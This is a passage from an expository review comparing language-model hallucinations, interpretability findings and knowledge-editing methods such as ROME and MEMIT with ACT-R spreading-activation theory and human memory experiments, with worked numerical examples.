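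Association predicts a model's confidence in a wrong answer better than it predicts which wrong answer the model gives. Confidence here is the average probability of the answer's tokens. Among GPT-3.5's wrong answers, the partial correlation between confidence and co-occurrence with the subject, holding the other popularity measures constant, was 0.50 for films and 0.66 for songs. In the open-weight models it ranged from 0.14 to 0.46. There was almost no correlation for birthplaces, perhaps because few articles mention both a player and a city.

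Right answers usually have stronger associations with the subject than hallucinated ones do. The researchers could tell right answers from wrong ones using only how often a model's answer co-occurred with the subject, succeeding 88% of the time for films and 87% for songs, but only 62% for birthplaces. This method wouldn't work if hallucinated answers were typically the strongest associates. Most errors about films and songs seem to result from a weak link between the subject and the right answer, with no single wrong answer strongly linked to the subject.

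### Knowledge overshadowing

In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) changed how often a rival appeared in training to test whether its popularity causes errors, which counting articles can't show. They call it knowledge overshadowing when a model's answer fits most of the question but ignores a word that should have changed it. For example, a model answered "Kim Jong Un" when asked for a famous singer in North Korea.

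The researchers trained some models on sequences of random tokens and others on invented facts. One set of facts placed five events in Dubai and one in Istanbul, and all six questions began with the same words. The trained model then tended to answer "Dubai" whichever event the question described. To describe such errors, the researchers defined four quantities:

- R is the relative hallucination rate. It is the rate at which the model wrongly gives the popular answer to questions about the rarer fact, divided by the rate at which it correctly gives that answer to questions about the popular facts.
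- P is relative popularity, the number of training examples with the popular answer divided by the number with the rarer one.
- L is relative length, the number of tokens in the whole question divided by the number in the part that distinguishes it.
- S is the number of parameters in the model.

In the Dubai example, P is 5. If the model answers "Dubai" to 90% of the questions about events in Dubai and 45% of those about the event in Istanbul, R is 0.45 / 0.9, or 0.5. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", only "singer" distinguishes the question from more common ones about famous people in North Korea. The researchers count one token for "singer" and six for the rest, so L is 7.

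They found that R grows with the logarithm of each of the other three quantities when the remaining two stay fixed:

R = α log(P/P_c)
R = β log(L/L_c)
R = γ log(S/S_c)

The Greek letters and the values marked c are constants. Under the first equation, multiplying P by a given factor always adds the same amount to R. If R is 0.2 when P is 2 and 0.4 when P is 10, it should be 0.6 when P is 50. These lines, fitted to the models trained on random tokens, predicted R for the models trained on invented facts with an average relative error of 8%.

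In the sets of invented facts, the rarer fact always had one training example, while the popular answer had between 2 and 100. The right answer became harder to recall as the popular answer became more frequent, even though the right answer's own frequency never changed. This is good evidence for competition between associates, and it resembles Anderson's finding that in people, relative frequency matters more than absolute frequency.

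ACT-R also contains a logarithm of P, but in the activation rather than the probability. The words that the questions share should favour the popular answer by ln P units of activation. Suppose the distinguishing words favour the right answer by 2.3 units and the noise parameter t is 1. The chance of the popular answer is then 17% when P is 2, 50% when it is 10 and 83% when it is 50. These three points lie on a straight line against log P, as the law predicts. The ACT-R curve bends only near its ends, reaching 91% when P is 100, where the line would give 98%. The line must also fail eventually, because it would pass 100%. Over the range that Zhang and colleagues tested, the two would be hard to tell apart.

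The law and ACT-R differ more clearly on the effect of length. If attention is divided equally among the L tokens, as in ACT-R, the distinguishing part gets a share of 1/L. With a link strength of 2, it contributes 2 units when L is 1, 0.2 when L is 10 and 0.02 when L is 100. Nearly all of the effect of length should therefore appear by L = 10, whereas under the law R rises as much from 10 to 100 as from 1 to 10. A transformer doesn't have to divide its attention equally, so this mismatch counts against ACT-R's rule for attention more than against the idea of competing cues.

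The third equation has no counterpart in ACT-R. It is surprising because larger models generally recall more facts, but both can be true because R measures how often one answer displaces another, not how many facts a model knows. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at finding general patterns and therefore absorb rare exceptions into them.

It is doubtful that the trend continues in current models. The largest model in the training experiments had 13 billion parameters. The researchers give examples from much larger models, including one in which DeepSeek-V3 credited a paper to the author of a better-known paper on a similar subject. But single examples can't show a trend with size, and newer models have since replaced these models.

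Ni and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. As size increased, the share of wrong answers that were more popular than the right one went from 56% to 48% to 55% for films, and from 60% to 44% to 52% for songs. It rose only for birthplaces, from 73% in the smallest model to 79% in the other two. This evidence is indirect because the figures don't measure R, but they show no general tendency for larger models to make more popular errors.

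An overshadowed word still leaves a trace in the model's output. To find it, Zhang and colleagues remove a word from the question, see how the probabilities change, and favour the answers that the word made more likely. They score each answer y as

log P(y | full question) − log P(y | question without the word)

Suppose a model gives a North Korean singer a probability of 10% when the question includes the word "singer" and 2% when it doesn't, and gives Kim Jong Un 40% and 60%. The word multiplies the singer's probability by 5 and Kim's by 0.67, so the singer ranks first after the subtraction. In spreading-activation terms, the subtraction removes what the rest of the question contributes and leaves only the associative strength of one cue. On a set of overshadowed questions about when events happened, it raised the accuracy of a Llama 2 model from 41% to 65%. In many of these cases, the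 model had evidently learned the link from the neglected word to the right answer, but the dominant answer had outranked it.

### Misleading words in the prompt

A prompt can also strengthen a rival answer, even if the model knows the fact. *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-2 correctly places the Eiffel Tower in Paris, but places it in Chicago after the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is not in Chicago". LLaMA-2-7B made the same mistake when the prompt repeated the sentence eight times.

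The researchers tested this with 21,919 factual prompts on GPT-2, LLaMA-2-7B and two versions of Gemma-2B. Before each prompt they put a sentence such as "Do not think of Guam", up to five times, where Guam was a wrong answer. With each repetition, the wrong answer more often became more probable than the right one. Naming the right answer instead, as in "Do not think of Paris", made it more likely to rank above the wrong one. As with semantic leakage, the word itself affected the models' answers, while the instruction not to think of it had little effect.

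Copying from the prompt could explain most of this. To rule it out, Jiang and colleagues replaced the answers with related words, such as "France" when the wrong answer was "French". The wrong answers still gained, so association must play a part.

They also analysed a small artificial version of the problem, in which a one-layer transformer must name a hidden word after reading a series of related words. They proved that, given enough clues, the transformer can do this almost without error by attending equally to every word and scoring each candidate by the share of the prompt's words that are its close associates. This is the activation equation with equal attention, link strengths of 1 and no base level. If six of ten words are close associates of Paris and the other four are close associates of Chicago, the scores are 0.6 and 0.4. Adding five more associates of Chicago changes the scores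 to 6/15 and 9/15, or 0.4 and 0.6, so the transformer answers Chicago even though the six associates of Paris are still in the prompt.

Full language models are more complicated than this. Instruction-tuned Gemma could partly account for "not", and LLaMA, the largest of the four models, needed much more repetition than GPT-2. All four are small and old, so the experiment is weak evidence of how easily today's models are misled.

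### False memories for word lists

People also remember words they never heard when they hear enough related ones. Roediger and McDermott (1995), in *Creating False Memories*, read students lists such as "bed, rest, awake, tired, dream", in which every word relates to a missing word, here "sleep", which psychologists call the critical lure. The students wrote down the lure after 40% of the lists in the first experiment and after 55% in the second, which used longer lists. They wrote down other unlisted words much less often, so they weren't just guessing.

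Spreading activation offers a natural explanation, in which each word on the list activates "sleep" a little and the total is enough to make it feel familiar. James Deese had already found in 1959 that the direction of the links matters. How often a list's words brought the lure to mind correlated at 0.87 with how often people falsely recalled it. Some lists whose words were strong associates of the lure, but rarely brought it to mind, produced no false memories. Stadler, Roediger and McDermott, in *Norms for word lists that create false memories*, also found large differences between 36 such lists.

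Roediger and McDermott saw a difficulty with this explanation. If the lure only felt familiar, the students should have said they knew it was on the list without remembering hearing it. Instead, they claimed to remember hearing more than half of the lures they accepted. They may have consciously thought of "sleep" while listening to the list and later mistaken the thought for a word they had heard.

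Miller and Wolford (1999) suggested another explanation, that people may require less evidence to accept a word that so obviously fits the list. This explains recognition more easily than recall, because participants in a recall test don't see the missing word.

Cao and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a prompt with 120 words from eight of these lists and asked which test words it had seen. The table shows the percentage of test words that GPT-4.1 and the students each labeled old.

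| | Studied words | Critical lures | Other unstudied words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, first experiment | 86% | 84% | 2% |
| Students, second experiment, lists they had not recalled | 65% | 72% | 11% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 11.4% | 5.3% |

For the first experiment, the last column includes only words unrelated to the lists. The model's behaviour resembles human false memory only slightly, although Cao and colleagues call the two consistent. The students could hardly distinguish the lures from words they had heard, while GPT-4.1 rejected almost nine in ten lures. Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B rejected every lure, although both had been less accurate than GPT-4.1 in the fan experiments.

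The models had an advantage over the students, who had to rely on memory, because the list was still in the prompt and an attention head could check whether a word was there. GPT-4.1 made far more false alarms in the fan experiments, where looking up single words didn't help. Tests with a list in the prompt are therefore weak evidence about false memories of training text. Zhang and colleagues' invented facts are a closer comparison.

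### Recognising an unfamiliar subject

The activation equation has no mechanism for declining to answer. ACT-R has a retrieval threshold, so it can fail to answer, but the threshold applies to the activation of the answer. If someone asks where an invented basketball player was born, a popular city could pass the threshold on its base-level activation alone. A better safeguard would check whether the player is familiar.

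Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found signs of such a check in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models about players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal vectors into simpler features, to look for features that distinguished known from unknown entities.

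Some features were active almost only for known entities and others almost only for unknown ones, whether the entity was a player or a song. The features that separated known from unknown entities most clearly were in the middle layers. One unknown-entity feature in Gemma 2 2B responded to "Michael Joordan" and to the film title "20 Angry Men", which both closely resemble familiar names. If familiarity simply spread from similar names, the model should have treated these as known too.

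The features also affect what the model does. When the researchers strengthened the unknown-entity feature in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, the model declined to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. When they altered its weights so that no component could write to this feature, it declined far less often. Strengthening the known-entity feature slightly reduced refusals, and in one case made the model invent facts about a nonexistent player called Wilson Brown.

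These interventions were strong, about twice the size of the vector they changed, and the effects were weaker in the two larger models. However, the researchers found the features in the base model, before it was trained to decline questions. Chat training therefore seems to have used a distinction already present in the base model.

The features probably work partly through attention. The heads that fetch facts about a subject attend to it more when it is known. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature reduced this attention even for known subjects, and strengthening the known-entity feature increased it. In ACT-R terms, W_j depends on how familiar the cue is. This resembles Reder and colleagues' proposal that familiar concepts send out more activation.

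Lindsey and colleagues found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of features that promotes "I don't know" responses is active by default, and features for known entities switch it off. The researchers suggest that many hallucinations happen when a name is familiar enough to switch off this default but the model lacks the particular fact.

A spreading-activation theory could add such a check without changing how answers compete. The check would determine whether the model answers, and activation would determine which answer it gives. If the subject is familiar but the requested fact is missing, the model should then tend to name something closely tied to that subject, such as the producer of a well-known film. If the subject is obscure and the check fails to stop the model from answering, it should give an answer that is popular in general, as GPT-3.5 seems to have done with the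 players' birthplaces. Researchers could test this by sorting wrong answers by how strongly the known-entity features responded to the subject.

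## What else changes when one fact is edited?

If a model stored its facts as a network of links, changing one fact should also affect related facts. Researchers can test this with knowledge editing, which adjusts a model's weights to change its answer about one fact. If someone edits a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model should also say that people near the tower speak Italian, and it should still place the Arc de Triomphe in Paris. But edited models often get both kinds of question wrong.

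### How ROME edits a fact

Meng and colleagues followed their causal tracing experiments with an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It changes one matrix, W, in a middle MLP layer. They treat W as a linear associative memory that returns a value for each key. For the Eiffel Tower, the edit has three steps.

1. Choose a key, k∗, for the subject. The model reads "Eiffel Tower" after each of about 50 short, randomly generated texts, and k∗ is the average of the vectors that reach W at the last token of the name.

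2. Find a value, v∗, that produces the new answer. An optimiser tries different outputs for the layer at that token, looking for one that makes "Rome" as probable as possible. It also penalises outputs that change how the model completes "Eiffel Tower is a", so that the model still treats the subject as a tower.

3. Change the matrix so that it returns v∗ for k∗, with as little effect as possible on what it returns for other keys.

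The formula for the third step is

W_new = W + (v∗ − W k∗) (C^(−1) k∗)^T / (k∗^T C^(−1) k∗)

The edit adds a rank-one matrix, which is a column of numbers multiplied by a row. The matrix C, which Meng and colleagues estimate from a sample of Wikipedia text, records which directions keys usually point in. Its inverse shifts the change towards directions that few other keys use.

The paper that introduced ROME tested it on GPT-2 XL. After an edit, the new answer was more probable than the old one in nearly every case, and this held for 96% of reworded prompts.

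### How far the edit reaches

To see what the edit does to another key k, we can multiply the new matrix by it:

W_new k = W k + r (v∗ − W k∗), where r = (k∗^T C^(−1) k) / (k∗^T C^(−1) k∗)

The ratio r measures how much a key overlaps with the edited key. The edited key itself has an r of 1 and gets the full change, while a key with an r of 0 gets none.

For example, let the key for the Eiffel Tower be (1, 1) and the key for the Arc de Triomphe (1, 0). The value for France is (1, 0) and the value for Italy is (0, 1). Before the edit, the matrix is W = [1, 0; 0, 0], which returns France for both landmarks. Suppose also that ordinary text uses the first direction more than the second, so that C = [7, 0; 0, 3]. The overlap is then

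r = (1/7) / (1/7 + 1/3) = 0.3

Without C, it would have been 0.5. Moving the tower to Italy requires a shift of (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1), and the new matrix is

W_new = [0.7, −0.7; 0.3, 0.7]

After the edit, the model returns (0, 1) for the tower, which is Italy, as intended. For the Arc de Triomphe it returns (0.7, 0.3), so France still scores higher, but by less than before. If a second edit moves another French landmark to Italy with the same overlap and shift, the result for the arch becomes (0.4, 0.6), and the model places it in Italy.

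In a semantic network, a change should instead spread along links to facts that depend on where the tower stands. Nothing about the arch depends on the tower, yet the edit shifts the model's location for the arch towards Italy because the two have similar keys. A question about Rome's landmarks uses the key for Rome, and if that key doesn't overlap with the tower's, the edit can't add the tower to the answer. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that ROME works in only one direction, so changing both "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and the reverse statement takes two edits.

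The two kinds of spread are hard to tell apart when closely linked things also have similar keys. They differ most clearly for consequences whose keys overlap little with the edited key, and for similar subjects whose facts should stay the same. Researchers have tested edited models on both kinds of case.

### Consequences that do not follow

Changes that should follow logically from an edit are called ripple effects. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced the RippleEdits benchmark to test them. It contains 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 edits to randomly chosen subjects and 1,000 edits to popular ones, each with about 19 to 27 test questions. One edit gives the musician Prince another sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The table shows four of the six kinds of test, with ROME's average accuracy on GPT-2 XL.

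| Test | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences | Carminowe's siblings should now include Prince | 26.5% |
| Questions that continue from the new answer | The professions of Prince's siblings | 37.9% |
| Questions that reach the edited subject through another | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records | 37.7% |
| Other facts about the subject | Prince's mother should stay the same | 37.6% |

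Cohen and colleagues counted only successful edits, and only questions whose original answers the model had known. Even so, average accuracy over all six tests ranged from 38% to 66%, depending on the model and the editing method. Models did best when the question used another name for the subject, such as Prince Rogers Nelson for Prince, with at least 86.8% accuracy in every setting.

The two middle rows of the table require two-step recall, which is unreliable even in unedited models. The edit also leaves any shortcuts intact, such as a direct association between Paisley Park Records and the names of Prince's siblings. According to *RIPPLECOT* (2024), edited models do worse as the number of intermediate steps increases.

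The last row shows a different problem. The model recalled these facts correctly before the edit, which should not have changed them, but more than 60% of its answers were wrong afterwards. The formula suggests this happens because all facts about Prince use roughly the same key, so r is close to 1 for each of them. The search for v∗ protects only the completion of "Prince is a", so the model can still recall who his mother was only if the new value happens to preserve that information.

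Adding one fact to a subject's fan can't explain damage on this scale. The randomly chosen subjects had an average of 13 facts in Wikidata, the database behind the benchmark, and the popular subjects had an average of 115. Under the fan formula, one more fact would lower the strength of each of the others by about 0.07 for the random subjects and less than 0.01 for the popular ones. With ACT-R's usual noise, a fact with a 95% chance of recall would still have at least a 94% chance.

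The evidence is mixed on whether edits do more damage to obscure subjects, as the fan formula predicts. When an edit added an item to a list, such as a new sibling, GPT-2 was better at keeping the existing items for popular subjects. But after ROME edits to LLaMA (7 billion parameters), accuracy on other facts about the subject was 39% for random subjects and 21% for popular ones. In GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters), it was 51% for both. Accuracy on logical consequences was much lower for popular subjects, falling from 53.8% to 5.5% for ROME on GPT-J. Cohen and colleagues suggest that more facts have to change when the subject is popular. The title of *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) also goes against the fan formula's prediction. That study checks for damage across all the facts a model answers correctly, without first choosing which ones are related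 to the update.

Models handled the consequences of a new fact better when it was in the prompt than when it was edited into the weights. Cohen and colleagues left the weights unchanged and stated the new fact before each question, in a sentence beginning "Imagine that". This beat ROME by more than 10 percentage points in GPT-NeoX and by 29 in LLaMA. These models could therefore often work out what followed from a fact they had just read, even when they failed to do so after the same fact was edited into their weights.

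### Neighbours that change

Meng and colleagues used the CounterFact dataset to test whether edits affect similar subjects. For example, after an edit that changes one French speaker's native language to English, the model should still predict that Montesquieu spoke French. They counted how often the right answer was more probable than the newly inserted one. In GPT-J, it was more probable for 83% of facts about similar subjects before editing and 79% after a ROME edit, but only 10% after ordinary fine-tuning on the new fact.

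The damage from ROME looked small partly because the test questions didn't mention the edited subject. In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) edited a small version of GPT-2 to place the Louvre in Rome. When a prompt mentioned the Louvre before asking for Barack Obama's birthplace, the edited model output "Rome". The scores of related words such as "Vatican" also rose. The researchers then repeated the CounterFact test, adding a sentence that stated the edit before each question. The table shows how often GPT-J ranked the right answer above the inserted one. MEMIT is a later version of ROME that spreads the change over several layers.

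| Editing method | Question alone | Question after a sentence stating the edit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 63% |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 79% | 54% |
| ROME | 79% | 33% |
| MEMIT | 82% | 40% |

The unedited model also got worse, by 20 points, because the added sentence contains the wrong answer and primes the model to give it. The model edited with ROME dropped 46 points, so priming from the prompt explains less than half of that drop.

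Overlap between keys probably isn't the main cause of the rest, because the neighbouring subjects' keys overlap with the edited key equally in both tests. Only the second test puts the edited subject in the prompt. The edit may have made the value for "Louvre" so strong that attention heads bring "Rome" into the answer to any later question. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues call such facts "loud". The effect resembles semantic leakage, where a word influences the answer regardless of whom it describes, except that here the edit created the association.

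### Gradient similarity

Several studies try to explain why edits affect some facts and leave others unchanged. Training changes each weight in proportion to a gradient, which measures how much changing that weight affects the probability of an answer. If two facts have similar gradients, a weight change that makes one more probable should do the same for the other. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured this similarity before an edit and compared it with how well the edit spread afterwards.

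For a single matrix, we can work out how this measure relates to the overlap between keys. The gradient of a fact is g k^T, where k is its key and g is the direction in which the output would have to move to make its answer more probable. When we multiply the gradients of facts x and y element by element and add up the results, we get

(g_x · g_y) (k_x · k_y)

The first product is positive if moving the output towards one answer also favours the other. The second is the plain overlap between the keys, without the correction by C. Because of the first product, gradient similarity can take the relation into account, which r can't do. For example, two facts about Prince have the same key, but changing the fact about his siblings may not move the output in a direction that affects the answer about his mother.

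Qin and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL and LLaMA 2 7B with ROME and MEMIT and tested the consequences with RippleEdits. The correlation between gradient similarity and the success of ripple effects was at most 0.85. However, the results formed two clusters, which the researchers think correspond to successful and failed edits, so the correlation may partly show that failed edits had no ripple effects.

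Gradient similarity also helps to explain some errors. After an edit made Leonardo DiCaprio a Syrian citizen, the models completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients of the statement and its negation were very similar. Similarly, models trained on narrative text gave "Copperton" nearly the same probability with and without "not". When asked which language DiCaprio spoke, the models also tended to answer "Syria", which had a much higher gradient similarity with the edited fact than the correct answer, "Arabic". In a bilingual model, the gradient similarity between the Chinese and English versions of a fact was close to zero, and edits in one language rarely carried over to the other.

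Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation between gradient similarity and changes to facts that should have stayed the same. If gradient similarity predicted spread in general, it would also predict this accidental damage. They also note that the correlation they did find doesn't establish causation.

### Overlapping storage

*Knowledge in Superposition* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) measured the ratio r directly for every pair among 128 facts, in every layer of 11 models with up to 13 billion parameters. Superposition means that a network represents more things than it has dimensions, so their vectors can't all be perpendicular. Most values of r were close to zero, but some were much larger, and no layer was free of overlap. Within the same model family, larger models had less overlap.

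Some of the overlaps look arbitrary. In the first layer of GPT-J, r was 1.00 between Vladimir Mayakovsky, a poet, and Vladimir Bukovsky, a dissident. It was also 1.00 between "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1". If an edit in that layer makes French the native language of one Vladimir, it does the same to the other. Hu and colleagues conclude that such pairs are closely related, but the names in each pair also end in the same characters. A key in the first layer depends heavily on the last token of the name, so the overlap may reflect spelling more than meaning. ROME normally edits middle layers, where the model has already combined the parts of the name.

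According to the formula, the effects of successive edits add up. Each edit shifts every stored fact whose key overlaps with its own, including facts edited earlier. Hu and colleagues therefore regard superposition as the fundamental reason models fail after many edits. But their mathematics gives only the change in one layer's output, which later layers could reduce or amplify. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) similarly attributes unwanted side effects mainly to correlations between internal representations, and *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) uses such entanglement to predict where an edit will spread.

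### Distorted representations

The size of a side effect also depends on v∗ − W k∗, the distance between the old value and the new one. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) studied this distance in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, using a small transformer trained on an artificial world of 2,048 entities. The entities were arranged in a ring, like the months of the year, and also in two other rings with unrelated orders. The model learned facts such as which entity comes three places clockwise from another in the second ring.

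Before editing, the model answered 94–99% of these questions correctly, and its internal vectors for the entities also formed rings. The researchers then used ROME to replace one correct answer with an entity one to four places away. They measured distortion as the relative change in the distances between all pairs of entity vectors. The table shows the results for one of the two rings that the edit should not have affected.

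| Distance from old answer to new one | Loss of accuracy | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 place | 1.9 points | 1.8 |
| 2 places | 66.7 points | 20.8 |
| 3 places | 75.5 points | 25.3 |
| 4 places | 75.4 points | 27.3 |

More distant answers caused more distortion and more errors, but distance doesn't fully explain the pattern, since moving the answer two places instead of one increased the loss 35-fold. The damage also didn't follow the links between facts. When the new answer was three places away, accuracy fell by 77.1 points for the edited ring and by 75.5 and 76.1 points for the other two. If the change had spread along links within the edited ring, accuracy should have fallen much more there than in the other rings.

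Even edits that corrected a mistake lowered accuracy by about 22 points on average. Across these edits, distortion accounted for 90.5% of the variation in accuracy loss. Nishi and colleagues treat this and the effect of distance as evidence that distortion causes the errors, but say they have no formal proof. Their main model had only two layers, so one edit could do far more harm than it would in a large model.

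They also used MEMIT to edit the order of the months in Llama 3 8B, making 36 changes such as changing the month eight months after January from September to August. As the new answers moved further from the correct ones, the ring that the months form in the model's representations became more distorted, and the model's score on a general reasoning test gradually fell. This supports the same explanation, although the test involved many edits at once and the effect was much smaller.

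### Newer editors and realistic tests

Side effects matter less if the edits don't work, and published success rates have been far too high. In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), Yang, Sun and colleagues used six editing methods to correct wrong answers to ordinary factual questions. The average success rate was about 96% in standard tests, but 38.5% when the researchers tested an edited Llama 2 model as people would use it.

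Many standard tests of model editing supply the correct earlier words of the answer as the model produces each next word, and cut off its output at the length of the right answer. Without that cutoff, the model may repeat the answer or go on to contradict it. In Llama 3 8B, letting the model generate until it stopped by itself lowered the success rate of the editing method ROME from 78% to 56%. On Llama 2, ROME succeeded 58.5% of the time, while two newer methods that store edits in separate memory modules, WISE and GRACE, succeeded 21.6% and 1.2% of the time.

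A single edit did little harm to unrelated questions. But after 1,000 edits in a row, ROME succeeded on only 0.1% of the edited questions, and the edited models answered at most 3% of unrelated questions correctly. GRACE left unrelated answers intact but succeeded on only about 2% of the edited questions. In a smaller experiment with MEMIT, the first 20 edits worked well until later edits overwrote them, as we would expect if the shifts add up.

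Two newer methods each address one of the two kinds of failure. AlphaEdit restricts the change to directions that existing keys don't use, which should bring r close to zero for the facts it protects. But when Nishi and colleagues tried it on their artificial rings, distortion again grew with distance. *ChainEdit* (2025) uses logical rules to extend an edit to the facts that should follow from it. It has to add the links between these facts from outside, whereas a semantic network would already contain them.

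### Priming after learning

Models learn new facts more often through ordinary training than through editors like ROME, and ordinary training also has side effects. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) trained models on one unusual text at a time. The 1,320 texts, written by Gemini 1.5 Pro, ranged from plain facts to randomly ordered words. Each ended in one of 12 keywords: three each of colours, places, jobs and foods.

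One text describes hurricanes as popular gathering places and ends by associating joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, a model also used "vermilion" for the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin. Sun and colleagues call this priming, although it comes from a change in the weights and not from a word in the prompt. They define the priming score as the average, over a set of unrelated questions on the same theme, of

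P(keyword after training) / P(keyword before training)

If the probability of "vermilion" as the colour of sand rises from 0.1% to 5%, that question contributes 50 to the average. Priming was much weaker for questions on other themes, such as jobs.

The researchers trained a separate copy of the model on each text. The best predictor of the score was the keyword's probability at the end of the text, measured before training. Texts caused priming when this probability was below about 10^−3 and very little when it was above. The pattern held in models from the PaLM-2, Gemma and Llama families. It appeared after the model had seen a text just three times, with other training in between. The relationship between keyword probability and priming was much weaker when the text was in the prompt instead.

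A surprising keyword doesn't automatically inflate the score. Each keyword had 110 texts, and the test questions had the same starting probabilities for all 110, so score differences among those texts must come from what the model learned from each one.

This result suggests error-driven learning, in which the weights change more when the model's prediction is further from the text that follows. In standard training, the size of the gradient on the keyword's logit at each step is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the keyword's current probability. The gradient shrinks only as the model learns to expect the word, so it stays large for longer when the word is less expected at the start. Base-level activation is hard to reconcile with the result because it counts reading "vermilion" once as one use, however surprising the word is. Strengthening a link doesn't explain the result either, since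 the text links vermilion to joy and hurricanes and never mentions sand.

We can estimate the total change from how far the keyword's log odds have to rise to bring its probability to 90%. They have to rise by 4.4 units from 10%, 9.1 from 0.1%, and 13.7 from 0.001%. If other questions about colours use some of the same weights, a larger change should also make "vermilion" more likely in their answers. This predicts that priming increases smoothly as texts become more surprising, with no threshold.

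The explanation also doesn't account for a difference between models. If a large change in one place causes priming elsewhere, priming should increase as the model memorises the text. Priming and memorisation increased together over the first five training steps in PaLM-2, but not in Llama or Gemma. Sun and colleagues say they don't know the mechanism.

They did find two ways to reduce priming by about 50–95%. The first is to rewrite the text with intermediate ideas that make the keyword less surprising. They tried these "stepping stones" on the four texts per keyword that had caused the most priming. The median priming score fell by 75% in PaLM-2 and 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original text. This is the best evidence that surprise causes priming. Because the texts were chosen for their extreme scores, some of the drop could be regression to the mean. But rewording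 the texts or adding their logical consequences reduced priming by less, so regression probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

The second remedy is to discard the largest 8% of the weight changes. In PaLM-2, this cut the median priming score by 96%, while the model still remembered most of what it had learned from the text. It also worked in Gemma and Llama. The researchers found the method by accident, after noticing that smaller weight changes caused less priming. If strengthening one link both stored a fact and spread it to other questions, removing the spread would also weaken the fact, so the two must depend on partly different weight changes.

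In an initial test, Sun and colleagues also trained models on two texts at once, and each text caused as much priming as it did alone. They offer no explanation, but the two texts always had different themes, such as a colour and a job. Keywords rarely spread to questions on other themes, so there was little opportunity for interference. The fan effect predicts the same result, because it only applies to facts that share a concept. Training a model on two texts about colours would be a more demanding test, because "vermilion" and "mauve" would then be competing answers to a question about the colour of sand.

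## Why are some facts hard to overwrite?

Besides causing side effects, an edit can fail to replace the old answer. In ACT-R, learning a new answer adds a chunk that competes with the old one, which keeps the base-level activation from all its past uses. This predicts that frequent, well-connected facts should be harder to replace, and that an old answer should return when the prompt contains cues linked to it.

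Suppose an edit leaves the new answer 2 units more active than the old one. If these are the only candidates and the noise parameter t is 1, the model recalls the new answer 88% of the time. If a word in the prompt then adds 3 units to the old answer alone, the old answer leads by 1 unit and the model recalls it 73% of the time, even though the edit is as strong as before.

### Learning a second answer

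Psychologists study this kind of competition by teaching people one response to a cue and then another. In proactive interference, the first response makes the second harder to recall, and retroactive interference is the reverse. A fact that resists editing in a model would be a case of proactive interference.

In 1959, Barnes and Underwood taught people to pair nonsense syllables with words, then taught them a new word for each syllable. At the end they asked for both words, so that people didn't have to choose between them. After long practice with the new words, people could recall only about half of the old ones. Barnes and Underwood concluded that learning the new word had weakened the old association, not merely added a competing one. We can also ask whether editing a fact in a model weakens the old association or only adds a competing one.

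*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026) adapted this design to prompts and tested 39 language models. Each prompt assigned values to 46 categories, such as "impressionism" to visual art, and then repeatedly replaced them. The model had to name either the first value or the latest one. With three values per category, average accuracy was about 94% on both questions. With 300, it was 25% for the first value and 3% for the latest. Over the whole range, every model had more trouble with the latest value, so proactive interference was stronger. In people, retroactive interference is usually stronger in immediate tests of word pairs, although long practice with the first list can reverse this.

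When models failed to give the latest value, 56% of their errors were other values from the same category. Larger models were better at recalling the first value, but size explained only 6% of the variation in how well they recalled the latest one.

This experiment is only an analogue of editing, because the models' weights never change. All the values remain in the prompt, and the model has had no more practice with the first than with the last. The model also has to work out the order of the values, whereas a fact in the weights has no label for when the model learned it. Chattaraj and Raj suggest that transformers give too much attention to early text, which would explain the result but wouldn't be evidence about old facts in the weights.

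### Are popular facts harder to edit?

In *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*, Ma, Ju and colleagues (2024) tested the first prediction by editing Llama 2 with ROME and MEMIT and grouping the edits by popularity. They measured popularity in three ways: the subject's monthly Wikipedia views, its number of Wikidata connections, and the number of two-step Wikidata paths between the subject and its old answer.

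Edits to popular facts worked almost as well as edits to other facts when the question kept its original wording, but much worse when the question was rephrased. The table shows roughly how far success on popular facts fell below average for rephrased questions.

| Measure of popularity | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia views of the subject | 14 points | 11 points |
| Connections of the subject | 21 points | 13 points |
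| Paths between subject and old answer | 9 points | 7 points |

These results support the prediction, but the first two measures describe the subject rather than the fact. The third comes closest to measuring how strongly the subject is linked to the old answer, and it mattered least.

An edited model can fail a rephrased question without giving the old answer. Across all the facts, the model edited with ROME failed to give the new answer to 25% of the rephrased questions, but the old answer appeared in only 2% of its responses. One reason is that the model didn't know many of the old facts well. Before editing, it gave the old answer to 32% of the original questions, or 57% when the prompt included examples. Standard editing tests may therefore underestimate how strongly well-known facts resist editing.

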